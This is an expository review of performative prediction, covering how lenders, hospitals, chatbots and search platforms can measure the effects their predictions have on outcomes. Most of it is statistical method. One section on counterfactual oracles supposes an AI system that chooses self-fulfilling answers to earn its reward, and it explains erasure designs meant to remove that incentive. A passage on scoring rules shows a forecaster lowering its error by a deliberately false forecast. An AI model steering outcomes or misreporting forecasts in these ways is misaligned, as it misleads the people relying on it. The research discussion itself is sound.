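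The method keeps a region of candidate parameter values and deploys a model from inside it. It uses the resulting data to find in which direction a change of parameters would reduce the loss, discards the part of the region that lies the other way, and repeats this on what remains. After the last deployment, it calculates how often the predictor should use each of the models it has tried. The distribution map can be anything, even one with jumps, but the loss must be convex in the parameters, meaning that it never curves downward. Without convexity, even an approximately stable mixture may not exist. No method can reach high precision with substantially fewer deployments. If the response is weak enough that εβ/γ is at most 1, the predictor can average the parameters of the mixture into one stable model and stop randomising.

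This makes stability much easier to reach than it was in 2020. But the method only searches for a mixture that no single model can beat on the data the mixture produces, and a bank could find such a mixture without learning how many defaults its scores cause.

### When accuracy conceals harm in medicine

In medicine, a model that passes its accuracy checks may still be harming patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and treats only the patients with the best predicted survival, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy,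 so the hospital is withholding treatment from the patients who would benefit.

The usual check is discrimination, which is how often the model ranks a patient who survives above one who does not. Suppose the two kinds of tumour are equally common. When everyone receives radiotherapy, 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% of those with fast-growing tumours survive six months. The standard measure of discrimination, in which 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, is then 0.60. If patients with fast-growing tumours go untreated and their survival falls to 20%, the measure rises to 0.71, and the model looks better because the patients it ranked low are dying sooner.

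Discrimination can also fall because patients are benefiting. If a hospital that used to treat nobody starts treating patients at high risk of a heart attack, and the treatment works, their risk moves closer to everyone else's and the model becomes less able to tell them apart. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out which changes signal harm, but only when there is one yes-or-no feature and the previous policy was to treat everyone or no one.

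Calibration, the agreement between predicted and actual frequencies, is no safer a guide. In the same setting, they prove that if a model is calibrated both on the historical data and after deployment, then it either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment makes no difference to the outcome. So if a hospital requires calibration both before and after deployment, only models that don't change patients' outcomes can meet the requirement.

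### Forecasting the outcome of each action

*Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* (Zezulka and Genin, 2025) argues against anticipating a response merely to be accurate. Its example is a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. The model rated patients with asthma as low risk because hospitals had always sent them straight to intensive care, where they did well. If doctors trusted the rating and sent these patients home, more of them would die and the forecast would be wrong. A forecaster who foresaw this and wanted only to be accurate would have to predict a moderate risk, in the hope that the patients would get a moderate level of care and their outcomes would match the forecast.

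They propose forecasting what would happen under each available action, that is, the patient's risk if admitted and the risk if sent home. A bank would likewise forecast default at the low interest rate and at the high one. These are the potential outcomes of the two rates, and the bank could use the forecasts to choose a rate without guessing how its staff would react to a score.

Boeken and colleagues show that a forecast of the outcome given each action has a definite right answer if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action and nothing else influences both the action and the outcome. Under these conditions, the outcome given the action does not depend on the forecast. In their example, officials impose distancing whenever the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases exceeds one-half, and distancing always works. No single probability of many cases can then be right,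 but a forecast of many cases without distancing and few with it is right whatever the officials do.

Even so, ordinary scoring rules may reward a false forecast of this kind. In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt, a decision-maker wants the action that is more likely to succeed. One action succeeds half the time and the other a quarter of the time. An honest forecaster expects a squared error of 0.25, because the decision-maker will choose the better action. If the forecaster instead claims that the better action succeeds only 20% of the time, the decision-maker chooses the worse one, and the expected error falls to about 0.19. The decision-maker never tries the better action, so the false forecast goes undetected. One remedy is to pay the forecaster according to how well the decision turns out, plus an accuracy bonus too small for the forecaster to gain by causing a worse decision.

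Estimating these forecasts from records is harder than defining them. Zezulka and Genin's proposal requires that no unrecorded factor influence both the action and the outcome, and that people have already tried each action in similar cases. The second requirement fails in their pneumonia example if hospitals always admitted patients with asthma to intensive care, because the records then don't show what happens when such a patient goes home. The same lack of overlap prevents the bank from learning M.

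Their proposal also assumes that announcing the forecasts does not change the effect of each action. A doctor who hears that a patient will do well in hospital might become complacent, and a patient who overhears a bad forecast might respond less well to treatment. Zezulka and Genin think such effects are usually negligible when one person chooses the action and another carries it out, and when staff communicate the forecasts carefully. That seems plausible for a loan officer who sets a rate, but less so for a teacher who both reads a dropout warning and teaches the student.

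### When people react to a rule they expect

People can also anticipate the predictor. Borrowers who hear that a bank is about to introduce a new scoring rule may change their behaviour before it has scored anyone. Zezulka and Genin mention people who open new lines of credit to look better in the data. They regard such reactions to a whole system as harder to foresee than the effect of a prediction about one person. Perdomo links the subject to the Lucas critique in economics. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people's behaviour depends on the policies they expect, so a relationship estimated under one policy may not hold under another.

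People's reactions can also undo a predictor's attempt to steer outcomes. Even if the predictor correctly anticipates how people will respond to its predictions, using that knowledge can change the response. In a scenario that Zezulka and Genin invent, caseworkers in Graz reserve job training for unemployed people at moderate risk. The modellers want more women to receive training, so they label more women as moderate risk. This works at first. Then the caseworkers notice that the scores have shifted, suspect that they now understate the risk, and start to reserve places for people labelled low risk, who are more often men.

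Economists who study the effect of a new policy usually assume no anticipation, meaning that until the policy starts, people behave as they would if it were never coming. Let Y_t(g) be a person's outcome at time t if the policy starts at time g, and Y_t(∞) the outcome if it never starts. The assumption is that Y_t(g) = Y_t(∞) for every t before g. Before-and-after comparisons depend on this assumption because they use the period before the start to represent life without the policy.

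Suppose 10% of a bank's new loans would default under its old rule. In January the bank announces that from July its scores will count credit card debt. Some people pay off their cards in the spring, and only 8% of the loans made in those months default. Of the loans made from July on, 7% default. The new rule has lowered defaults by three percentage points, but comparing spring with summer shows a fall of only one point.

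The bias can also go the other way. If people with large card debts hurry to borrow before July, defaults on the spring loans might rise to 12%. If 9% of loans then default under the new rule, the comparison shows a fall of three points, although the true effect is a fall of one.

A comparison group does not solve this. In difference-in-differences, the analyst subtracts the change at a similar bank that kept its old rule. This removes the effect of a recession or anything else that hits both banks equally, but only the first bank's customers were preparing for the new rule. If τ is the true effect after July and a is the change that had already taken place by the spring, the method estimates τ − a, which is −3 − (−2) = −1 in the first case and −1 − 2 = −3 in the second.

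The analyst can instead use loans made before the January announcement as the baseline. This works only if nobody had heard of the plan earlier. Van Amsterdam and colleagues warn that general trends and other policies introduced at the same time distort before-and-after comparisons of medical models. An earlier baseline makes both problems worse because it leaves more time for other changes.

The definitions of M and the basic distribution map also exclude this kind of anticipation. M(x, ŷ) takes a person's features as given, but someone who pays off a card has changed them, perhaps without ever applying for a loan. The spring loans depend on a model that the bank has not yet deployed, and the basic distribution map does not allow such dependence. The bank could try to calculate the reaction by assuming that borrowers do whatever serves them best under the new rule, but it would still need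 to know when they heard of the rule and what they expected it to be. Even a comparison of borrowers whose scores the bank had assigned at random would miss this reaction, because all of them had prepared for the same rule.

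## Randomising predictions to measure their effect

Randomising its scores would give the bank the overlap that its ordinary files lack. In the earlier example, outcomes follow Y = 0.5x + 0.3ŷ and the bank gives every borrower a score equal to x. Suppose the bank now flips a coin for each borrower with x = 1 and issues a score of either 0.5 or 1.5. Borrowers with the lower score fall behind by 0.65 on average and those with the higher score by 0.95, so raising the score by one point adds 0.3 to the outcome. An outcome model with a weight of 0.4 on both x and ŷ fitted the old files perfectly, but it predicts a gap of 0.4 between the two groups. The model that ignored the scores predicts no gap.

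The argument does not require outcomes to follow a straight line. Write Y(ŷ) for a borrower's potential outcome under the score ŷ. If a lottery picks the score, then

E[Y | X = x, Ŷ = ŷ] = E[Y(ŷ) | X = x, Ŷ = ŷ] = E[Y(ŷ) | X = x] = M(x, ŷ).

The first equality holds because anyone who receives the score ŷ shows the outcome Y(ŷ). The second holds because the lottery makes the borrowers who drew ŷ a random sample of those with features x, so on average they respond as the whole group would. The bank can compute the average on the left from its records. It may give some borrowers a higher chance of a low score than others, as long as that chance depends only on features it has recorded.

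### Which new models the data can evaluate

A lottery reveals M only at the scores it sometimes issues. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues turn this into a condition called output overlap. A new model has output overlap with the old one if it gives people only those scores that the old model could have given to people with the same features. In symbols, for every x and every set of scores S,

if P[f_new(x) ∈ S] > 0, then P[f_old(x) ∈ S] > 0.

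Their Proposition 4 states that, when this condition holds, data gathered under the old model identify M at every combination of features and score that the new model would produce.

Suppose the old model adds noise to each score, with every value between −0.2 and 0.2 equally likely, and the bank is considering f(x) = 0.5x. A borrower with x = 0.3 would get a score of 0.15. The old model gives such borrowers scores from 0.1 to 0.5, so the data cover this change. A borrower with x = 1 would get 0.5, but the old model gives these borrowers only scores from 0.8 to 1.2. The bank has issued many scores of 0.5 to people with lighter debts, but those people may respond differently. The data therefore cover the new model only for borrowers with x between −0.4 and 0.4. If the bank instead considered f(x) = 0.9x, each score would move by only a tenth of x, so the same data would cover everyone with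 x between −2 and 2.

When the noise varies continuously, nobody receives a score of exactly 0.15, so the bank has to estimate M at 0.15 from borrowers with nearby scores. This works where M changes smoothly. If the interest rate jumps at a cutoff near 0.15, the bank should use only scores on the same side of the cutoff as 0.15.

The bank could also extrapolate beyond its data by assuming that a given change in score has the same effect at every level. It would estimate the slope of 0.3 using noise of up to 0.2, and could then apply that slope to a borrower whose score falls from 1 to 0.5. The accuracy of the forecast would depend on that assumption.

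### How much noise, and where to add it

With full randomisation, the bank draws every score at random from the whole range. This identifies M everywhere, but the bank can't use what it knows about its borrowers while the experiment lasts. Bounded noise keeps each score close to its usual value and identifies M only near that value. Laplace noise lies between the two, because most scores barely move but any score is possible. Its density is exp(−|η|/b)/(2b), where η is the noise and b sets its typical size. Differential privacy, a technique for releasing results without revealing much about any one person's data, often uses Laplace noise, so an organisation that already adds it for privacy gets the randomisation without an extra step.

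The table compares the designs for 1,000 borrowers with x = 1. Scores near 0.9 help evaluate f(x) = 0.9x, and scores near 0.5 help evaluate f(x) = 0.5x.

| Design | Borrowers scored 0.85 to 0.95 | Borrowers scored 0.45 to 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed formula | 0 | 0 |
| Bounded noise, up to 0.2 either way | 250 | 0 |
| Laplace noise, b = 0.1 | 192 | 3 or 4 |
| Full randomisation from −2 to 2 | 25 | 25 |

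Laplace noise satisfies output overlap for every new model, so with unlimited data the bank could evaluate any of them. In practice, only three or four borrowers in every thousand would be relevant to the larger change. Full randomisation is better for evaluating that change but much worse for the small one.

In simulations with 200,000 records, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found that even slight noise in the predictions let an outcome model recover their effect. Smaller datasets need more noise. If outcomes are linear in x and ŷ, the standard error of the estimated effect is about σ/(s√n), where σ is the standard deviation of the random variation in outcomes, s is the standard deviation of the noise and n is the number of borrowers. Doubling s therefore reduces the standard error as much as quadrupling n. With σ = 1 and s = 0.1, the standard error is 0.02 for 200,000 borrowers and 0.14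 for 5,000, which is almost half the true effect of 0.3.

The bank can also leave the scores alone and randomise the decision that follows them. Suppose the bank assigns interest rates by lottery and finds that, among borrowers of a certain kind, 12% default at the low rate and 30% at the high rate. M is then 12% for any score that leads to the low rate and 30% for any score that leads to the high one. The bank has to test only two rates instead of a range of scores, and its staff never see a false score. As with forecasts of each action's outcome, this works only if the score affects default through the rate alone. If loan officers also watch high scorers more closely, the lottery does not measure that part of the score's effect.

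### Testing whether predictions have any effect

Before measuring M in detail, a predictor may want to know whether its predictions change outcomes at all. In *Actions Have Consequences*, Brandon Gower-Winter and Georg Krempl propose a test for this called Outcome Performativity A/B Detection, or OPAB. It applies when there are two possible predictions and two possible outcomes. For each person, the tester flips a fair coin to choose the prediction, 0 or 1, without looking at the features. The tester then records the outcome in a table with a column for each prediction and a row for each outcome. Once all the outcomes are recorded, the tester compares the two columns with a chi-squared test, or with Fisher's exact test if a cell is empty. If a difference at least as large as the one observed would arise less than 5% of the time when predictions had no effect, the tester concludes that the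 predictions affect outcomes.

An organisation can run OPAB while it is still collecting training data, before it has a model to deploy. But someone has to act on the random predictions for their effect to show. A bank that randomised its predictions but charged every borrower the same rate would find no effect, even though its scores might affect outcomes later. Outcomes such as loan defaults also take months to arrive, and the published method does not yet handle that delay.

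Gower-Winter and Krempl give a formula for the number of people needed in each group:

N = χ² [2(p₀ + p₁) − (p₀ + p₁)²] / [2(p₀ − p₁)²]

Here p₀ and p₁ are the outcome rates under the two predictions, and χ² is the value the test statistic must reach, which is 3.841 at the 5% level. For default rates of 10% and 15%, N is about 336.

To see where the number comes from, suppose the experiment turns out exactly as expected, with 33.6 defaults in one group and 50.4 in the other. If predictions had no effect, the best guess for each group would be 42 defaults and 294 repayments, so each count is off by 8.4. The statistic divides the square of each deviation by the expected count and adds up the four cells, which gives 2 × 8.4²/42 + 2 × 8.4²/294 = 3.84. This only just reaches the cutoff, so chance will push the real result above it only about half the time.

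The paper calls N the estimated minimum for detecting an effect, but N is too small to detect one reliably. A bank that used it would run the experiment on 672 people in total and miss a real five-point effect about half the time. To detect the effect 80% of the time, the bank should replace 3.841 with (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 7.85, which raises N to roughly 680 or 690 per group. Smaller effects require far more people, with about 2,500 per group needed to tell 10% from 12.5% with the same reliability.

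Gower-Winter and Krempl call the range of effects too small to detect with a given budget a "region of indistinguishability". In their simulations, ten people per group were enough when the two rates were very different, but 10,000 were too few when the rates were nearly equal. Their formula puts the edge of this region where a test has a 50% chance of detecting the effect, so a tester could easily miss some effects outside it too.

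Gower-Winter and Krempl also compared OPAB with a method that needs no randomisation and instead monitors a deployed model's true positive rate, the share of actual positives it identifies, for changes. OPAB detected effects more consistently with a tenth of the data. In these simulations, a prediction could change the outcome only if it was wrong. Random predictions are wrong about half the time, so they trigger the effect much more often than an accurate model's predictions do. The comparison is rough because Gower-Winter and Krempl had to rebuild the other method from its published description. OPAB's sensitivity also has a drawback, since in practice real people would receive the wrong predictions it depends on.

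### Clicks on a fashion site

For a test on real data, Gower-Winter and Krempl used the Open Bandit dataset from ZOZOTOWN, an online fashion store. For part of these data, the store chose at random whether a recommended item appeared on the left, in the centre or on the right of the page. Gower-Winter and Krempl dropped the centre position, treated left or right as the prediction, and treated a click as the outcome. The test gave a p-value of 0.014 for the men's data and 0.87 for the women's, so position appeared to affect clicks only in the men's data.

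They then drew 1,000 random samples of each size from the men's data. OPAB detected an effect in 9% of samples of 10,000 and in 52% of samples of 100,000. The effect was tiny, with a correlation of 0.004 between position and clicks, and clicks were rare. When they discarded enough non-clicks to make the two outcomes equally common, OPAB detected the effect in 23% of samples of 1,000. Collecting enough clicks for such a sample, however, required randomising far more than 1,000 displays.

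The case study shows how hard small effects are to detect, but it is weak evidence about predictions because an item's position on a page is not a forecast. The 52% comes from resampling the same records that produced the p-value of 0.014, so it does not independently confirm that the effect exists. The paper uses the women's data to estimate the rate of false alarms, but the p-value of 0.87 does not prove that position had no effect in those data. A claim that the two groups differ would need a direct test of the difference between them.

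### Effects that cancel out

OPAB compares the two groups as wholes, which amounts to assuming that a prediction has the same effect on everyone. It can therefore miss opposite effects that cancel out, as in an example from Kim and Perdomo. Let x and ŷ each be +1 or −1, with both values of x equally common, and let the probability of the outcome be 1/2 + βxŷ. If β = 0.3, predicting +1 rather than −1 raises the probability from 20% to 80% for people with x = +1 and lowers it from 80% to 20% for people with x = −1. Across everyone, the outcome occurs half the time under either prediction. However many people took part, OPAB would detect an effect only as a false alarm, at the usual 5% rate.

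A positive result from OPAB is therefore informative even if effects vary, but a negative result may only mean that the effects cancel out. If the tester looked only at people with x = +1, the formula would require just five or six people in each group. But many features create many possible subgroups, and a tester who checks twenty of them at the 5% level should expect one false alarm if predictions have no effect.

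Even though the random data identify M, a model fitted to them does not necessarily recover it. Kim and Perdomo point out that a standard logistic regression on x and ŷ would give both a weight of zero in this example, because neither is related to the outcome on its own. It would predict 50% for everyone. This model cannot represent M because it has no term for the product of x and ŷ.

### Learning enough to choose decisions

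The analyst could add the missing term if they knew what it was. But a bank that uses fifty features may never see two borrowers who match on all of them, and M may be too complicated to learn from the bank's data. Kim and Perdomo therefore aim only for an outcome model that leads to good decisions, even where it is wrong about M.

The bank first lists the decision rules it wants to compete with and the loss functions it might care about. A loss function measures how bad each combination of features, score and outcome is. For a given loss, the bank can use its outcome model, as it would use M, to find the score with the lowest expected loss for each borrower. The model is a performative omnipredictor if, for every loss on the list, the rule that assigns these scores does at least as well in reality as the best listed rule, up to a small error.

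To achieve this, the outcome model has to forecast the average loss of certain rules to within ε. It has to do so for every rule on the list and for the rules that the bank would derive from the model itself. Let f be the rule derived for some loss, and let h be any rule on the list. Then

true loss of f ≤ forecast loss of f + ε ≤ forecast loss of h + ε ≤ true loss of h + 2ε.

The outer steps rely on the forecasts being accurate. The middle step holds because f is constructed to have the lowest loss that the model forecasts for any rule.

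The data come from a trial that assigns every score with equal probability. If there are ten possible scores, about a tenth of borrowers receive the score that a given rule would have given them. Their outcomes are a random sample of the outcomes under that rule, so the bank can estimate the rule's loss without deploying it. The algorithm searches for a rule and a loss for which the model's forecast is off by more than ε, corrects the model and searches again. In the example above, the regression forecasts a rate of 50% under the rule ŷ = x, but people who happened to get that prediction have a rate of 80%, so the algorithm finds the error and corrects it. The algorithm makes at most on the order of 1/ε² corrections. The number of people needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules and losses, so the lists of rules and losses can be very long.

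Such a model can be wrong about every borrower. Suppose two kinds of borrower are equally common, but at a certain score one would default 10% of the time and the other 30%, and none of the listed rules or losses distinguishes between them. A model that forecasts 20% for both gets every relevant average right, and the bank loses nothing by using it to choose among those rules. If the bank later wants a rule that treats the two kinds differently, the guarantee no longer applies, whereas M would still give the right answer.

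Kim and Perdomo extend the guarantee to changes in the mix of applicants, provided the bank lists the possible changes before training. Their result also assumes that the bank has a good method for finding the best listed rule in an ordinary learning problem. That may be difficult with a very flexible class of rules.

### Randomness that systems already produce

Some systems already randomise in normal operation. A chatbot can give different answers to the same question, and many recommenders choose partly by chance. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026) shows how to use this randomness if the operator logs some extra data. For each interaction, the operator must also record an item that the system could have shown but did not, and how likely that item was compared with the one shown. The paper calls such records logged counterfactual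 exposures.

Their main example is a language model that writes pitches asking people to approve a loan on a peer-to-peer lending platform. The model tailors two pitches to each respondent, and the platform sends one at random. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether concrete pitches work better than vague ones. Imagine 3,000 respondents in three equal groups:

| Pitches written for the respondent | Approvals if sent a concrete pitch | Approvals if sent a vague pitch |
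|---|---|---|
| Both concrete | 60% | – |
| One of each | 45% | 40% |
| Both vague | – | 20% |

The approval rate is 55% among people who received a concrete pitch and 27% among those who received a vague one. Most of this gap arises because the model writes concrete pitches for people who are likely to approve anyway. The logged alternatives let the analyst keep only the middle group, in which people received one kind or the other at random, and there the difference is five points. Because of this randomness, the analyst does not need to know why the model wrote those pitches for those people, and unrecorded traits that affect both the pitches and the approvals do not distort the comparison.

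If the system favours one item of a pair, the analyst has to weight the results. For example, if the pitch it sent was four times as likely as the alternative, that pitch had an 80% chance of being sent, so the respondent gets a weight proportional to 1/0.8. Some language models output the probabilities of their answers. If a model does not, the analyst can rerun it on the same prompt until it has produced the kind of pitch that the respondent saw, say, five times. If this takes T runs, then T/5 is on average exactly 1 divided by the probability of that kind of pitch.

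Reruns are valid only if they use the same model version, prompt and settings. Athey and colleagues suggest checking that, among respondents for whom reruns produce a concrete pitch 30% of the time, about 30% actually received one. The analyst has to leave out people who would almost always see the same kind of pitch, so the estimate does not apply to them.

The estimate also includes the effects of whatever tends to accompany concreteness. If concrete pitches contain more stories, the five points include the effect of the stories. Athey and colleagues argue that this is the right quantity for a platform deciding whether to favour concrete pitches, since the stories would come with them. They illustrate the method with a mathematical model, not data from real users.

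The method deals with content in general, but it could also measure the effect of predictions. A chatbot asked about the chances of getting a loan may by chance answer one user hopefully and another gloomily. An operator that logged an alternative answer each time could find out whether hopeful answers lead more people to apply. However, the operator could not separate the effect of the forecast from the effects of the tone or advice that came with it.

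### Withholding the prediction

A predictor can also randomise whether anyone sees its prediction. Stuart Armstrong's counterfactual oracle uses this approach. An oracle here is an AI system that answers questions, and one rewarded for answers that come true might choose self-fulfilling ones. In the version described in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017), a subsystem occasionally causes an erasure event, in which nobody reads the answer. The oracle is rewarded only in these cases, according to how well the hidden answer matches what happens.

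Let ∅ stand for issuing no prediction. The oracle does best by reporting M(x, ∅), the outcome to expect if nobody reads its answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) uses a causal diagram to show that this design removes the incentive for self-fulfilling prophecies, because what happens after people read an answer doesn't affect the reward. In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Wei Dai (2019) equates the design with ordinary supervised learning that continues during use and trains only on randomly chosen cases.

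Suppose 40% of a group of students would drop out if their school received no warning, and 25% would if it received one. The oracle reports 40%, the school helps, and 25% drop out. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that users who ask about future risks want forecasts like this one, which turn out wrong because people act on them.

The reward doesn't depend on what happens when people read the answer, so the oracle never has to learn the effect of the warning, M(x, ŷ) − M(x, ∅), which is a fall of 15 points. The operator could measure this effect by comparing outcomes after hidden answers with outcomes after similar answers that people read, because chance decides which answers stay hidden. But this would compare only the oracle's usual answer with showing no answer. If the oracle always reports 40% for these students, the operator wouldn't learn what a report of 20% or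 60% would do.

Hiding an oracle's answer does not always show what the questioner wants to know. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* gives the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is useful only if somebody tries the treatment even when the answer stays hidden, because otherwise there is no result to score. The paper also warns against asking a second oracle the same question after the first one's answer is erased. The first oracle might then forecast what happens when people read the second one's answer, instead of what happens when they read no prediction at all.

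### Objections to random scores

The most obvious objection is that a random score can hurt the person who gets it. Some borrowers would pay a high rate by chance and might default as a result. In medicine, a random forecast of death could lead doctors to give up on a patient they could have saved. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues write that an organisation may refuse to randomise to protect its users' welfare, to avoid harming third parties, or to preserve the commercial value of a service that people expect to be accurate.

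One reply is that a fixed formula also exposes people to effects that nobody has measured. If high scores cause defaults, a bank that never tests their effect will keep causing those defaults. Gower-Winter and Krempl add that a test before deployment can prevent a harmful model from going into use. This reply is strongest when the predictor doesn't know which prediction is better for the person, and much weaker when there is already good reason to think one is dangerous, as with a random forecast of death.

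The design of the experiment can reduce the harm. Bounded noise keeps every score close to the usual one. A bank could also randomly lower some borrowers' rates below what the formula requires and raise nobody's. The bank would bear the cost, and it would still learn whether lower rates prevent defaults. A school that can help only half of its high-risk students could hold a lottery among students with similar needs. It would help as many students as before, and nobody would receive a false forecast.

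Using fewer people also limits the harm, but it makes the experiment more likely to miss an effect. An experiment on 672 borrowers that misses a five-point effect half the time may be harder to justify than one on 1,370 that usually detects it, because the smaller one may expose people to random scores without the bank learning anything. Gower-Winter and Krempl suggest that if the effect is subtle and experiments are costly or unethical, it may be wrong to deploy a model at all unless another method can detect its effects.

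The law may also prevent randomisation. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues write that regulatory requirements on lenders prevent researchers from observing randomly assigned interest rates. Randomising the decision instead of the score does not avoid this problem, because the interest rate is the decision. But the South African lender that Karlan and Zinman studied did randomise the interest rates in its mailed offers to former clients.

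## Experiments on live platforms and the step from some users to everyone

Online platforms randomise more readily than lenders do. They regularly test changes, many of them to predictions, on random groups of users. A recommender system predicts which item each user is most likely to click and puts that item at the top of the page, where its position alone attracts clicks. Platforms are therefore a good place to measure the effects of predictions. But a test usually reaches only some users, and the effect may differ when the platform makes the change for everyone.

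### How much a firm could change

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a firm's performative power as the largest average change in people's data that the firm could cause by an action open to it. In symbols,

P = sup_{f ∈ F} (1/|U|) Σ_{u ∈ U} E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

Here U is the set of users and F is the set of actions available to the firm, such as deploying a different model. A user's data are z(u) under the firm's current conduct and z_f(u) if the firm takes action f, and dist measures the distance between them. The supremum, sup, is taken over all actions in F. For a video site, z(u) might be the minutes user u spends watching a certain genre. Hardt and colleagues designed the measure with competition law in mind, because older measures of market power rely on prices and market boundaries, which are hard to determine for a free online service.

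Measuring the effect of a single action gives a lower bound on P. If swapping two videos changes viewing by three minutes on average, P is at least three minutes, but some other action might change it by thirty. A small effect in one experiment therefore doesn't show that the firm has little power.

P includes effects that cancel out in a comparison of group averages. If a new model makes half the users watch 20 minutes more and the other half 20 minutes less, P is at least 20.

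A predictor would benefit from knowing that its performative power, P, is small. Hardt and colleagues prove that a model trained in the ordinary way on current data has a performative risk at most 4LP above the optimum, where L is the maximum change in loss per unit change in the data. A firm with little performative power therefore gains little by steering people. But experiments on single actions give only lower bounds on P, so they can't show that P is small.

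### The effect of swapping two positions

Suppose a platform scores every item for each viewer and displays the two with the highest scores, best first. Let δ be the largest gap between any viewer's top two scores. The platform can swap the top two items for all viewers at once by changing its scores by no more than δ. If F includes every score change of up to δ, P is at least the average change in consumption that the swap causes. This average is at least as large as the position effect, which is the average drop in consumption of the item that loses first place, because the position effect leaves out changes in the consumption of other items.

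This argument assumes no interference, meaning that changing one user's page doesn't affect how other users behave. It needs this assumption because studies of position measure the effect of changing one user's page, while P concerns a change to everyone's page. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner expect the assumption to hold in search advertising over short periods, since users don't see one another's clicks.

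Hardt and colleagues cite a 2015 study of search advertising by Sridhar Narayanan and Kirthi Kalyanam. Moving an ad from the second slot to the first added 4.8 clicks per thousand times the ad appeared, an increase of 21% over the second-slot average of 23.3. Narayanan and Kalyanam estimated this by comparing ads whose ranking scores put them just above or just below the point at which they would change places, not by running a randomised experiment. The figure therefore describes near ties, and the effect could be different where one ad clearly outscores the other.

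### An experiment on Google search

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured position effects by experiment without help from the search engine. They built a Chrome extension called Powermeter, which participants knowingly installed. Whenever a participant searched on Google or Bing, the extension hid the results page, applied a randomly chosen arrangement and then revealed the page. This took about 40 milliseconds, too short for people to notice. If a participant repeated a search, the extension kept the same arrangement. It recorded the positions of clicks but not the search terms or the sites visited.

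One arrangement, the control, left the page unaltered. Three others swapped the first and second results, the first and third, or the second and third. The remaining three hid the shopping boxes, hid both the boxes and the top ads, or hid both and also swapped the first two results. On Bing, where the team expected little data, it used only the swap of the first two results.

Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 participants made 56,971 clicks. The team discarded each person's first four days, when awareness of the study might have affected their behaviour, along with clicks on pages the extension could not read reliably. That left 45,625 clicks, 98.9% of them on Google. The first result received 43% of clicks when it kept its place and 24% when it moved to second, a drop of 44% (the paper's introduction gives 42%).

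The extension could hide content but not add any, so the researchers measured the effect of adding a shopping box by comparing pages that showed one with pages where the extension had hidden it.

| Change on Google | Searches included | Share of clicks lost |
|---|---|---|
| First result moves to second place | All | 44% |
| First result moves to third place | All | About 63% |
| Second result moves to third place | All | 39% |
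| Shopping box appears | Those with a box | 23% (first result) |
| Ads and box appear | Those with a box | 44% (first result) |
| Box appears and first result moves to second place | Those with a box | 53% |
| Ads and box appear and first result moves to second place | Those with a box | 66% |

The last four rows are based on much less data. Only 3.2% of clicks, fewer than 2,000 across all seven arrangements, came from searches that produced a shopping box. The Bing results, from about 600 searches, suggest an even larger position effect but are very imprecise.

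Whichever result appeared first received the most clicks, in every order tested. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt conclude that all these rankings are close to stable. A search engine that used clicks to check its ranking would find support for any of these orders. But relevance also affected clicks. The result that Google ranked first received more clicks in first place than the other results did when the extension moved them there.

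The researchers had contacted the 85 participants personally or by email, so the participants may not represent search users in general. They averaged more than 500 clicks each, and clicks by the same person tend to be alike, so the data contain less independent evidence than 45,625 clicks would suggest. However, the European Commission had reported a similar effect in the United Kingdom for a drop of two places.

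The design also assumes that an altered page doesn't change how the participant behaves on later searches. The researchers kept the changes small for this reason, and feedback from a trial round gave no sign that users noticed them. The Commission's experiment on Bing had to stop after a week because larger changes made the results noticeably worse.

### From lost clicks to lost traffic

The Commission was investigating whether Google had used its search page to favour its own price-comparison service. In 2017 it fined the company €2.42 billion for demoting rival services and displaying its own in prominent boxes, and the EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2024. To show how an experiment could inform such a case, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt estimate how much of a rival site's traffic Google could redirect. They multiply four numbers:

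| Factor | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the site's referrals that come from Google | 0.8 | Supposed, but close to a reported figure |
| Share of those that arrive while the site is among the top two results | 0.7 | Supposed |
| Allowance for a smaller effect in second place | 0.8 | Supposed |
| Share of clicks that the first result can lose | 0.66 | Measured |

The product, 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66, is about 0.30, so Google could redirect about 30% of the site's traffic. The first factor is close to the Commission's finding that up to 82% of traffic to price-comparison sites in the European Economic Area came through Google. The 2024 paper dates this finding to 2022, which can't be right because the decision was published in 2017. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the year as 2012. The third factor seems conservative, since the experiment found that the second result lost 39% of its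 clicks when it moved down one place, nearly as much as the 44% the first result lost.

The measured factor has several weaknesses. It comes from the small set of searches with shopping boxes, and it covers whichever sites ranked first, not price-comparison sites in particular. It also includes the effect of ordinary ads, which were not at issue in the case. Using the figure for boxes and demotion alone, 53%, lowers the product to 24%. But Google often demoted its rivals by several places, and the experiment measured the combined effect for a drop of only one. The calculation also treats every lost click as a lost visit, although some people would still reach the site by typing its address or in another way.

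If the average effect on visitors who come through Google is known, multiplying it by their share of traffic gives a lower bound on the average effect across all visitors. For example, if 80% of visitors come through Google, the average change in behaviour among all visitors is at least 0.8 times the average change among those 80%, because the change among the rest cannot be below zero.

### Comparing users who chose for themselves

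Critics object that platforms experiment on people without their consent. As platforms give users more settings to control, a possible alternative to experiments is to compare people who chose different settings. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms*, tested this alternative on four Twitter features, using data on millions of users for each.

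The features were personalised push notifications, personalised email notifications, the personalised timeline, and a filter that hides low-quality notifications. For each, Twitter had already run an experiment in which a random control group never received the feature. The treatment group received it by default but could turn it off, and between 1% and 10% did. Milli and colleagues first estimated each feature's effect from its experiment. They then ignored the control group and compared people in the treatment group who had kept the feature with those who had turned it off, as an analyst without an experiment would have to.

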